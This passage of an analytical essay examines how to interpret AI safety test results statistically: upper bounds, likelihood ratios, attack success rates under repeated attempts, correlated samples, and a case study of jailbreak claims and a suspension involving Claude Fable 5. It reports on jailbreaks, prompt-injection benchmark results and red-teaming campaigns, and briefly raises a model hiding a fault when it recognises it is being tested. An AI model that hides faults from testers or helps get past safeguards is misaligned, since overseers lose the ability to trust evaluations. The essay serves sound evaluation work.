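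The formula's weak point is the prior. Peirce rejected Laplace's rule because it gives an even chance to an event about which nobody knows anything, which he considered absurd. The other priors from the previous section change the figures. After 100 clean trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next thousand uses is 70% with the Jeffreys prior, 99% with the sceptical prior and 48% with the optimistic one. After 10,000 clean trials, it is 5%, 17% and 8%. But the larger test lowers the chance considerably under every prior.

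All four priors rule out a failure rate of zero, and allowing for one makes a much bigger difference than the choice among them. Suppose a reader gives even odds that the model cannot fail in this way and otherwise uses the uniform prior. After 100 clean trials, this reader would estimate the chance of a failure in the next thousand uses at only 0.9%, compared with 91% under the uniform prior alone. Even odds would be hard to defend for jailbreaks in general, since AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but they may be reasonable for a specific behaviour that nobody has seen in a similar model. The number of trials still matters to such a reader, because the estimate falls to about 1 in 110,000 after 10,000 clean trials.

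The number of trials also helps testers decide, before release, whether to continue testing. Keynes accepted that people should often gather more evidence before they act, but he found no clear principle for when to stop. Testers can at least use the formula to estimate how much the next tests are likely to reveal. Under the uniform prior, another 100 trials have a 90% chance of producing a failure if the testers have run only 10 so far, and a 1% chance if they have run 10,000. In the first case, the extra trials will probably change the estimate considerably and are likely to be worth running.

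### Reporting only the upper bound

If a summary has room for only one number, the upper bound is a much better choice than the point estimate, because it falls as the number of attempts rises and errs on the side of caution.

An upper bound on the failure rate doesn't show whether any failures occurred. No failures in 100 trials gives a bound of 2.95%, one failure in 160 gives 2.93%, and two in 213 give almost the same figure. These results are interchangeable for a reader who only wants to know whether the failure rate could be above 3%. But a single confirmed failure proves that the failure can happen, which 100 clean trials leave open.

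How much this matters depends on what the reader believed beforehand. With the uniform prior, the chance of at least one failure in the next thousand uses is 91% after the clean result and 98% after the single failure. For the reader who gave even odds that the model could not fail, the chances are 0.9% and 98%. The first figure is so low because the model may be unable to fail, and one confirmed failure rules that out.

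A failure also has practical consequences that an upper bound does not convey. The developer can study the transcript and may find the cause, and an attacker who learns of the failure may be able to repeat it. Kaur makes a related distinction between how often a model produces a harmful output and whether it can produce one at all. A reproduced failure is strong evidence that the model can, though the finding could be a false positive. If even a capable model would rarely produce the output, a clean result is almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

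Readers who see only a bound also cannot reliably calculate the number of trials from it. Even if they know there were no failures, a 95% upper bound of 2.95% implies 100 trials if it is one-sided and about 123 if it is the upper end of a two-sided interval. Writing "no failures in 100 trials (one-sided 95% upper bound 2.95%)" avoids this ambiguity and takes little space.

### Why the number of trials is not the whole of the weight

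Keynes said that only relevant evidence adds weight, and trials differ in how relevant they are. A tester who asks a model for ten thousand cake recipes will get no bomb-making instructions, whether or not the model would give them to someone who asked. The number of attempts is large, but the result does not distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. She compares an elevated failure rate, p₁, with an acceptable one, p₀. For a clean result in n independent trials, the ratio is

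((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^n

A reader multiplies the ratio by their initial odds that the failure rate is elevated. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer it is to zero, the more strongly the clean result supports the acceptable rate.

Her main example is a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is half that, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, and a reader who started at even odds would lower the probability of the elevated rate only from 50% to 44%. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%. The same clean result is therefore much stronger evidence against the elevated rate when the failure is more common.

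Kaur rearranges the formula to calculate how many clean trials are needed to reduce the odds by a chosen factor. The figures below again compare each elevated rate with half that rate.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds of the elevated rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divides them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
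| Divides them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires about ten times as many trials. Kaur uses 100,000 trials as an illustrative limit on how many testers can run. At a failure rate of 0.001%, even halving the odds takes more trials than that.

The row a developer needs depends on what is at stake. Kaur's rule is to release a model only if the expected loss from releasing an unsafe one does not exceed the expected loss from delaying a safe one. The largest acceptable likelihood ratio is 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse the unsafe release would be and O is the prior odds that the failure rate is elevated. If an unsafe release is 100 times worse than a needless delay and the prior odds are even, a clean result must divide the odds by 100. A developer who starts with odds of 1 to 10 needs to divide them only by 10, which takes about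 half as many trials.

Kaur also asks when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 trials and candidate failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the failure is stronger, because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.30. If the lower rate stays at half the higher, the two are equally strong when the higher rate is about 0.133%, or one in 750, and the clean result is stronger above that. Kaur uses this to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether.

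A clean result can be more informative than an observed failure without cancelling it out, because both can favour the lower rate. Kaur finds the clean result 1.4 times as informative when comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, but both results favour 0.5%. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure is also fewer than expected. Kaur points out that this happens whenever a rate above about 0.27% is compared with half that rate. The clean result outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when the higher rate is between 0.133% and 0.27%. A larger test lowers both ends of this range.

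A more basic objection is that the ratio depends on which two rates someone chooses to compare. For the same 520 clean prompts, comparing 0.1% with 0.05% gives 0.77, while comparing it with zero gives 0.59. The second figure is the strongest evidence this result can give against a rate of 0.1%, because no rate can be lower than zero. Comparing 0.1% with 0.09% gives 0.95, which makes the test look almost worthless. Kaur chose to halve the rate because, she says, safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. That is a sensible default, but someone who wanted to make a test look stronger or weaker could choose another pair. Reports that publish a ratio should therefore state both rates. If they also give x and n, readers can calculate the ratio for the rates that matter to them.

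Kaur's paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the laboratory of a security company. The source matters little for the formulas, since she claims no new mathematics and anyone can check them with a calculator. The failure rates are less certain, because Kaur either takes them from published estimates, which she describes as sparse, or assumes them for illustration. A developer can use the table to find how many trials a given rate would require, but still has to decide which rate is realistic.

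### Positive controls

Kaur points out that the failure rate depends not only on the model, as the calculation has so far assumed, but also on the testing procedure, including how skilfully the testers attack and how strictly they grade. She replaces the two rates with q₁, the chance that one run of the procedure finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. The likelihood ratio for a clean result becomes ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))^n.

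Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, that result is about 0.11 times as likely for an unsafe model as for an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). With a fixed set of prompts that produces failures in 0.1% of trials on unsafe models and 0.05% on acceptable ones, it would take about 4,400 trials without a failure to reach the same ratio. For a developer worried about a rare failure, improving the attack can be much more efficient than adding prompts.

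A clean result can be weak evidence even when the campaign has a high success rate against unsafe models. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a clean result gives a ratio of only 0.67, and five clean campaigns in a row give 0.13, which is still slightly weaker evidence than one clean campaign of the first kind. If the two success rates were equal, a clean result would be no evidence, however many times the testers repeated it. All these percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of a real procedure.

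To estimate q₁, testers need to run the same procedure on a positive control, a system they know has the fault, and count how often they find it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report the detection rate, and she considers a clean result impossible to weigh without it. Her view is too strong for a simple upper bound on how often a fixed set of prompts produces a bad answer, because that bound needs no control. But she is right about the larger claim that the model is free of the fault, because a procedure that rarely finds the fault will usually come up clean whether or not the fault is there.

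The other rate, q₀, is harder to estimate because it requires a model that testers already know to be acceptable. When they have none, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which errs on the safe side by making the clean result look weaker than it is. The positive control can make the result look stronger than it is. If the model under test recognises that it is being tested and hides the fault, while the control does not, the procedure will find the fault less often in the model than q₁ implies.

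The detection rate is also estimated from a limited number of trials, so the report should state that number too. Suppose testers find the fault in 9 of 10 runs on the control. By the exact method, the miss rate could be as high as 39.4%, so q₁ could be as low as 60.6%. With q₀ at 10%, a clean campaign against the real model might then have a ratio of 0.44 instead of 0.11. If the testers find the fault in 90 of 100 runs, the detection rate is still 90%, but the miss rate is at most 16.4% and the ratio at most 0.18.

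## Repeated attempts, related prompts and the unit that is counted

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that trials are independent and that what counts as one trial is clear. Both assumptions fail easily when testers try the same target many times. "No successes in 300 attempts" could mean that testers tried 300 forbidden requests once each (n = 300 trials, with an attempt budget of b = 1) or three requests 100 times each (n = 3, b = 100).

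### How a low rate compounds

Suppose a model refuses 300 different forbidden requests, each tried once. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1.0% per attempt. A real attacker can usually try again, however. If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of b attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^b

If p is 1% and b is 100, this is 63%. The clean result is so far compatible with an attacker succeeding on most of the requests when given 100 tries at each.

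Putting the upper bound for n clean attempts into this formula gives 1 − 0.05^(b/n) for an attacker with b tries, which is also the upper bound for n/b clean trials. For an attacker with 100 tries, 300 clean single attempts therefore give the same upper bound as three requests that were each tried 100 times without success.

| Clean single attempts (n) | Upper bound for 1 attempt | For 10 attempts | For 100 attempts |
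|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.30% | 2.95% |

These figures are upper limits, because for a given average success rate, repetition helps an attacker most when all requests are equally hard. An average of 1% could also come from one request in a hundred that always works and 99 that never do, in which case 100 attempts at each would break no more requests than one attempt. The limits assume that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure may exceed them.

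In the browser test of Claude Opus 5, the upper bound of 2.3% is for an attacker with ten tries at each scenario. For an attacker with 100 tries, in ten independent rounds of ten, the upper bound is 21%.

### Published rates at several budgets

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, so readers can see how much repetition raises the success rate of real attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which selected attacks from a contest among expert red-teamers that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The software developer Simon Willison describes Anthropic's launch chart, which includes rates for two competing models.

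*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives rates for Opus 5 and its competitors on another Gray Swan test, the IPI benchmark. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 also covers a coding test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts to refine its attack. The table's last column shows what the one-attempt rate would become if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

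| Model and test | One attempt | Larger budget | Published rate at that budget | Compounded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ART | 12.5% | 100 | 92.0% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1, ART | 12.6% | 100 | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
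| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |

The published rates rise steeply with the budget but always stay below the compounded rates. For Opus 5 the gap is small, and rounding accounts for part of it. A one-attempt rate between 0.15% and 0.25% would appear as 0.2% and compound to between 2.2% and 3.7%.

The ART figures for Opus 4.5 show that the gap arises because easy targets break early, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts. The first attempt broke 4.7% of the targets. Over the next nine attempts, the average chance of breaking a target that was still unbroken was about 3.9% per attempt. Over the following 90, it was about 0.65%.

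Allowing more attempts also changes how models compare. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro was 2.7 times the rate against Opus 4.5 with one attempt, but only 1.5 times with 100 attempts. A buyer who expects persistent attackers would overestimate the difference by relying on the one-attempt figures.

The system card for Opus 4.5 also reports a test of computer use in which no attack succeeded within 200 attempts per scenario when the model used extended thinking (a mode in which it reasons at length before acting), even without extra safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model had "fully saturated" the benchmark. The table of results does not give the number of scenarios, but every other rate at 200 attempts is a multiple of one-fourteenth (14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%), which suggests that there were only 14. If so, the upper bound on the share of scenarios that an attacker with 200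 attempts could break is 19%. Treating all 2,800 attempts as independent trials would give a bound of 0.11% on the success rate per attempt.

A test this small would also explain an odd result in the same table. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, the success rate at 200 attempts was higher with safeguards (92.9%) than without (85.7%). With 14 scenarios, that is a difference of one scenario, 13 compared with 12. The 78.6% that VentureBeat gave for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface would also be consistent with 14 scenarios, since it equals 11 out of 14.

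### A model of targets that differ in difficulty

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to predict the success rate with many attempts per request from a test with only a few. They give each forbidden request its own success probability per attempt, θ, and assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, Beta(α, β). The distribution describes how θ varies between requests, whereas in the earlier Bayesian calculations it described a reader's uncertainty about a single failure rate.

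A request withstands b independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^b. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives the share of requests that still hold:

Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + b) / (Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + b))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. When b is large, the expression is very close to

Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × b^(−α)

The attack success rate is 1 minus the share of unbroken requests, and each tenfold increase in the budget multiplies that share by 10^(−α). If α is 1, 90% of the remaining requests are broken with each tenfold increase, but if α is 0.2, only 37% are. A low α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, so the success rate rises slowly. One sentence in the paper states that a small α makes risk rise rapidly, which contradicts the paper's formula.

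To use the law, testers try each request a modest number of times, b₀, and fit α and β to the number of successes on each. They then multiply the share of requests on which all b₀ attempts failed by (b₀/b)^α to predict the share on which all b attempts would fail.

Feng and colleagues checked the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They tested 12 set-ups, combining three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two graders. In each set-up they ran 10,000 attempts per request, enough to measure the success rate at 1,000 attempts very precisely. They then predicted that rate from a random sample of only 100 of those attempts per request. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and by 6.05 in the worst case.

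For comparison, the researchers compounded the observed success rate for each request using the ordinary formula. The resulting estimates were off by 12.04 points on average, and every error was an underestimate. This method has the same weakness as a point estimate of 0%, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero, which stays at zero however many attempts follow.

The ranking of attack methods can also change as the number of attempts grows. In one set-up with GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distributions gave one method a success rate of about 27% of requests on a single attempt and another about 15%. The second method was ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had broken 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the first. If testers use the attack that works best on a single attempt, a model may therefore look well protected but be weak against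 a more persistent attacker.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the law. The beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 set-ups. Among the other three, Feng and colleagues found unusually many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. They used one set of text requests and did not test the most expensive frontier models. In every set-up, at least 72% of the requests had succeeded within 1,000 attempts, so the law has not been tested on a system that resists well. Its remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, and underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error for a safety claim.

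A beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds if it is repeated enough times. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of requests never succeeds, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. In the ART results for Opus 4.5, the beta distribution that matches the rates for one and ten attempts predicts about 85% for 100 attempts, but the published rate is 63%. A much cruder assumption fits better. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the targets and no chance on the rest, the rates for one, ten and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34% and 63%.

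On that assumption, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would break only 63% of the targets. If the share of unbroken targets instead kept falling as it did between 10 and 100 attempts, the attacker would break 79%. The three published rates aren't enough to tell which projection is right, so testers who need to know what happens at 1,000 attempts would have to run much closer to that many.

The law doesn't help when no attempt succeeded on any request, because the best-fitting distribution then puts every θ at zero and predicts a success rate of zero at every budget. The testers can report the ceiling for independent attempts, but to learn more they have to test with the larger budget.

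### Ten samples of one prompt

Language models generate text partly at random, so testers often collect several answers to each prompt. Suppose they collect ten answers to each of 100 prompts and find no failures. If the 1,000 answers were independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.30%. But a model that has firmly refused a request once will probably refuse it again, so the tenth answer to a prompt adds much less information than an answer to a new prompt.

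Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often repeated answers to the same prompt agree. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at four levels of randomness. A grader labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, between 93.8% and 96.5% of the answers to a prompt had that prompt's most common label, depending on the model, so the answers are far from independent. Still, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once, although some of the changes came from the grader.

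Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable. This is true when the aim is to find out whether a model will refuse a particular prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, a single answer matched the verdict from many answers 92.5% of the time. Testing each prompt once is less of a problem when estimating the average failure rate, because errors on individual prompts run in both directions and average out over many prompts.

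Statisticians correct for related trials with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of samples per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two samples of the same prompt, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the observed failure rate. Each sample contributes its own variance plus a fraction ρ of that variance for each of the other m − 1 samples of the same prompt. Dividing the total number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent samples that would provide as much information.

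With ten samples per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 1,000 answers then provide about as much information as 182 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.30% to about 1.6%.

Prompts can be related to each other too. Kaur points out that benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates or paraphrase the same request several times. If a benchmark had 25 prompts in each such family and a correlation of only 0.1 within families, the design effect would be 3.4. The 520 prompts of AdvBench would then be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the bound for a clean result would be 1.9% instead of 0.57%. Topics can have a similar effect. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers agreed, which was true of 89% of copyright requests but only 22% of hacking requests. A benchmark with many prompts from one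 topic has fewer independent chances to find a weakness in another.

### Why the effective sample size is an approximation

The design effect describes the variance of an average, whereas the bound for a clean result depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Correlated failures occur in clusters. A prompt that fails in eight of ten samples adds a lot to the variance, but just one of those failures is enough to rule out a clean result. Kaur therefore calls substituting an effective sample size into the usual formula a first-order heuristic, and recommends a beta-binomial model where the correlation matters.

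In this model, each prompt has its own failure probability, drawn from the same beta distribution as in the scaling law. The average failure rate is p = α/(α + β), and the correlation is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). The formula for surviving b attempts, with m in place of b, gives the probability that one prompt produces no failures in m samples. Raising that probability to the power of the number of prompts gives the chance of no failures in the whole test. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%.

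For 100 prompts, ten samples each and a correlation of 0.5, α and β add up to 1 and the bound is about 1.0%. This is lower than the 1.6% from the design effect, but more than three times the figure for independent trials. The bound depends on the shape of the distribution as well as on the correlation. If all failures came from a few prompts that fail half the time, and the rest never failed, the correlation would be about the same but the bound would be about 1.5%.

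When a test finds no failures, testers can't estimate the correlation between samples from its results. They have to take an estimate from an earlier model or a similar test that produced some failures, and say that they did so. Alternatively, they can count prompts instead of answers. If 100 prompts are sampled ten times each with no failures, the upper bound on the share of prompts that would produce at least one failure in ten samples is 2.95%. The failure rate per answer can't be higher than that share, so 2.95% is a valid upper bound for both units, whatever the correlation between samples, as long as the prompts themselves are independent.

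Testers with a fixed number of samples should therefore try new prompts before repeating old ones if they want to lower the bound on the average failure rate. Repetition is useful when they want to know how the failure rate varies between prompts, which the scaling law requires. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

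### Prompts, answers and environments

Even a report with exact counts can leave the failure rate unclear if it counts failures and tests in different units. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model released in 2023. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and took five answers to each, 1,640 in total. In four cases the model gave an answer that the grader judged more harmful than a standard refusal.

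Four of the 328 prompts failed, or 1.2%, with an exact two-sided 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Most users see only one answer, however, and the card does not report how many answers were harmful. It reports that one of the four prompts went wrong in about half its samples, presumably two or three of the five. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever any of its answers was harmful, between 5 and 18 answers were harmful, or 0.3% to 1.1% of all answers.

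Kaur argues that claims about deployment should rest on the rate per answer. That is right for ordinary users, but someone trying to extract forbidden content can ask again, and the rate per prompt is more relevant to that threat. A report that gave both rates would cover both cases. The unit can also be much larger than a prompt. Kaur counts a whole expert red-teaming campaign as a single trial because each step depends on the one before.

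Other published results set the attacker's budget in one unit and report the success rate in another. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with Opus 4.5, it gave an attacker 100 attempts in each environment but calculated the success rate as a share of the attacks the model encountered. Anthropic reports a rate of 1.4% with the newest safeguards and says each bar in its chart represents about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. A reader could easily mistake 1.4% for the chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts.

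The true figure for such an attacker could be far higher. Suppose the 1.4% came from 2,500 attempts in 25 environments. The 35 successes could all have come from one environment or been spread over all 25, so the attacker could have broken anywhere from 4% to 100% of the environments.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison between attack success rates meaningful. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the published rates must measure those quantities (measurement validity).

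Their main example of incoherence is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for an established one. Huang and colleagues generated 392 answers per prompt with their own method and kept the one that looked most harmful, but took only one final answer per prompt with the other. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try on every prompt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The reported difference therefore doesn't show which method is better.

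Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own version of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, using the same 100 prompts and varying the settings that control how random the answers are. The success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness. The success rate for the best of 49 attempts rose substantially, because more randomness lifted many prompts from almost no chance of success to a small one. Two systems can therefore have the same average success rate at one attempt and very different rates at 49, as the beta model predicts when the average stays the same and the spread changes.

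They also tested how much an attacker gains from persistence alone. Repeating plain requests up to 50 times, with no attack method, succeeded on 83% of 160 prompts against Llama 2 7B. In an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% against that model with a similar budget. The graders differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But when a developer reports that a new safeguard stops an attack method, readers also need to know how often simple repetition succeeds against the system at the same budget.

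Measurements can be invalid even if the budgets match. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities that Chu and colleagues had used to measure violations of OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one prompt, would be borderline for seven and would be plainly acceptable for two. Graders can also make different mistakes on different systems. In a worked example, two systems both fail half the time and a grader is 80% accurate on each. The measured attack success rates are 46% for the first system, where the grader misses more failures, and 60% for the second, where it raises more false alarms.

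Success rates measured with different attempt budgets can sometimes still be compared. If the attacker and the targets stay the same, extra attempts can raise the share of targets broken but never lower it. In Schneier's figures, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts against Opus 5. Sol's rate at 15 attempts must therefore be at least 3.1%, so the test favours Opus 5 even without the measured rate of 20.0%, subject to the usual uncertainty from a limited sample. If one model instead had a low rate at one attempt and the other had a high rate at 15, the figures would not show which model did better.

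Developers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the outcome of every attempt on every target. Feng and colleagues cite a formula from the testing of code-writing models that uses such a log. If c of the n₀ attempts on a target succeeded, the estimated chance that b attempts include at least one success is

1 − C(n₀ − c, b)/C(n₀, b)

where C(n₀, b) is the number of ways to choose b attempts from n₀. For a target that gave way in two of ten attempts, the estimate for three attempts is 53%. Averaging over all targets gives a success rate for any budget up to the one tested, so a reader could put two developers' results on the same footing. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own study because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

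## Expert red-teaming that ends without a break

Expert red-teamers adapt each attempt to the last refusal instead of working through a fixed set of prompts, so their 200th message may depend on what they learned from the first 199. These messages are therefore not independent trials, which is why red teams often report their effort in hours.

### What a thousand clean hours would show

Suppose a team finds breaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, however long it has been working. The chance that it finds nothing in T hours is

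e^(−λT)

Setting this to 5% gives λ = 3/T, the rule of three with hours in place of trials. For 1,000 hours without a find, the upper bound is 0.003 finds per hour, or one every 333 hours.

That is less reassuring when many people can attack at once. At this rate, a hundred attackers who spend ten hours each would together have a 95% chance of finding at least one break. As with clean trials, if we assume beforehand that every discovery rate is equally likely, the chance of finding a break in the next 1,000 hours is 50%.

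The upper bound can be stated per hour, per request or per campaign. For Trajectory Labs' clean campaign against Claude Fable 5.1, which took about 74 hours and 6,500 requests, it is one find every 25 hours or 0.046% per request. If the whole campaign counts as one trial, as Kaur recommends, the bound is 95% per campaign. All three bounds imply that a second campaign of the same size could have up to a 95% chance of success. Their predictions differ for a shorter or longer attack, because dividing a campaign into hours assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a find.

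### Why the discovery rate is not constant

Red-teamers learn as they go, so an attacker's fiftieth hour may be much more productive than the first, and short searches that find nothing are weak evidence about attacks that take a week to develop. For example, ten people working 100 hours each and a hundred people working ten hours each both put in 1,000 hours. If neither group finds anything, the constant-rate model gives the same upper bound of 26% on the chance that a new attacker would succeed within 100 hours. If each person's discovery rate instead grows in proportion to the time they have already spent, the bound is still 26% for the ten long searches but rises to 95% for the hundred short ones.

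The rate at which a team finds breaks can also fall as it runs out of ideas. A thousand hours from one team may then be worth less than 100 hours from each of ten teams with different backgrounds.

The testers' skill also matters. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Suppose this meant that such experts would need about 100 hours on average to find a break. If breaks occurred at a constant rate, only about one in 22,000 campaigns of 1,000 equally skilled hours would find none. Either the safeguards were much stronger than Anthropic was willing to claim, or it did not consider an average bounty hour equal to an hour of a top expert's time.

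Pay affects both how hard people search and whether they report what they find. Someone who wants to use a working method, or can sell it for more than the bounty, has a reason not to report it. If only half of all finds reach the developer, 1,000 hours without a report give an upper bound of one find every 167 hours, rather than one every 333 hours.

The rules of access also limit what a bounty can find. In the bounty for Fable 5, run with Gray Swan, participants had to work inside a version of Anthropic's coding tool, although they could write their own system prompt and add other tools. Anthropic also chose the tasks, which covered exploits, ransomware, worms and taking over a target system. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failed attempt was more likely to be due to the safeguards than to the model's inability to do the task. This was a useful precaution,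 similar in purpose to a positive control, but it doesn't show how often the testers would have found an existing weakness.

### The claim about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company had previously considered models of this class too dangerous for general release because of their skill at finding software vulnerabilities. It justified this release by citing new safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block risky requests. According to VKTR, the external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

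That claim left several questions unanswered. In the system card, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it unblocked most or all hacking tasks at once, and it described its safeguards as extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible". Participants in the private part of the bounty attacked Fable 5, while those in the public part attacked the older Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. A total in hours does not show how much of that time was spent attacking Fable 5.

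The system card also describes a successful attack. AISI tested the final launch version of the safeguards and within a few hours found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer malicious task but could not reliably get it to complete one. They were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

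How close AISI's method came to a universal jailbreak depends on what counts as a task. The method worked for single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it fell short on complete attacks carried out by an agent. "No universal jailbreak" therefore did not rule out a method that already got answers to some of the questions the safeguards were meant to block.

News reports gave a stronger impression. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was confident the new guardrails were enough to keep these dangerous skills out of the wrong hands. Someone who read only that article would have had no reason to suspect that government testers had already got past the guardrails.

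### Claims of a break and the suspension

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and published screenshots as evidence. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he had obtained useful information on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because getting past the model's own refusals does not disable the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company added that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

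On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that the Department of Commerce issued the order as export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic made a broader version of the original claim. It said that government bodies, private firms and its own staff had spent "thousands of hours in total" on red-teaming and that none had found a universal jailbreak, though one would probably be found eventually. Anthropic understood the order to be based on a possible narrow jailbreak, and objected that recalling models for this reason across the industry would stop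 nearly all new releases. The government's letter had not explained its security concern in detail.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Using it, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried on the demonstration could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the method had not exposed any ability unique to Fable 5.

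The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the method in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

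0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for AI systems, said it already had eleven bypasses for Fable 5 and expected to find more when the model returned. The company sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from a high count, and a list of bypasses gives little indication of how much harm each could do.

| Finding | What is established | What is open or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests before launch | Answers to single hacking questions within hours, and partial progress on longer tasks | How much the answers would have helped an attacker |
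| Pliny the Liberator's claim | Public claim with screenshots | Whether all the outputs came from Fable 5, and whether any were dangerous |
| Amazon researchers' report | Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities and wrote one demonstration exploit | Whether this justified suspending the model |
| 0DIN's count | The company's own figure of eleven bypasses | How serious they were |

None of these findings shows that the original claim was false. As of 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. But there had always been narrower jailbreaks, and the government apparently acted on one of them. The 1,000 hours of testing could not have ruled out such a jailbreak, because testers were counting universal ones.

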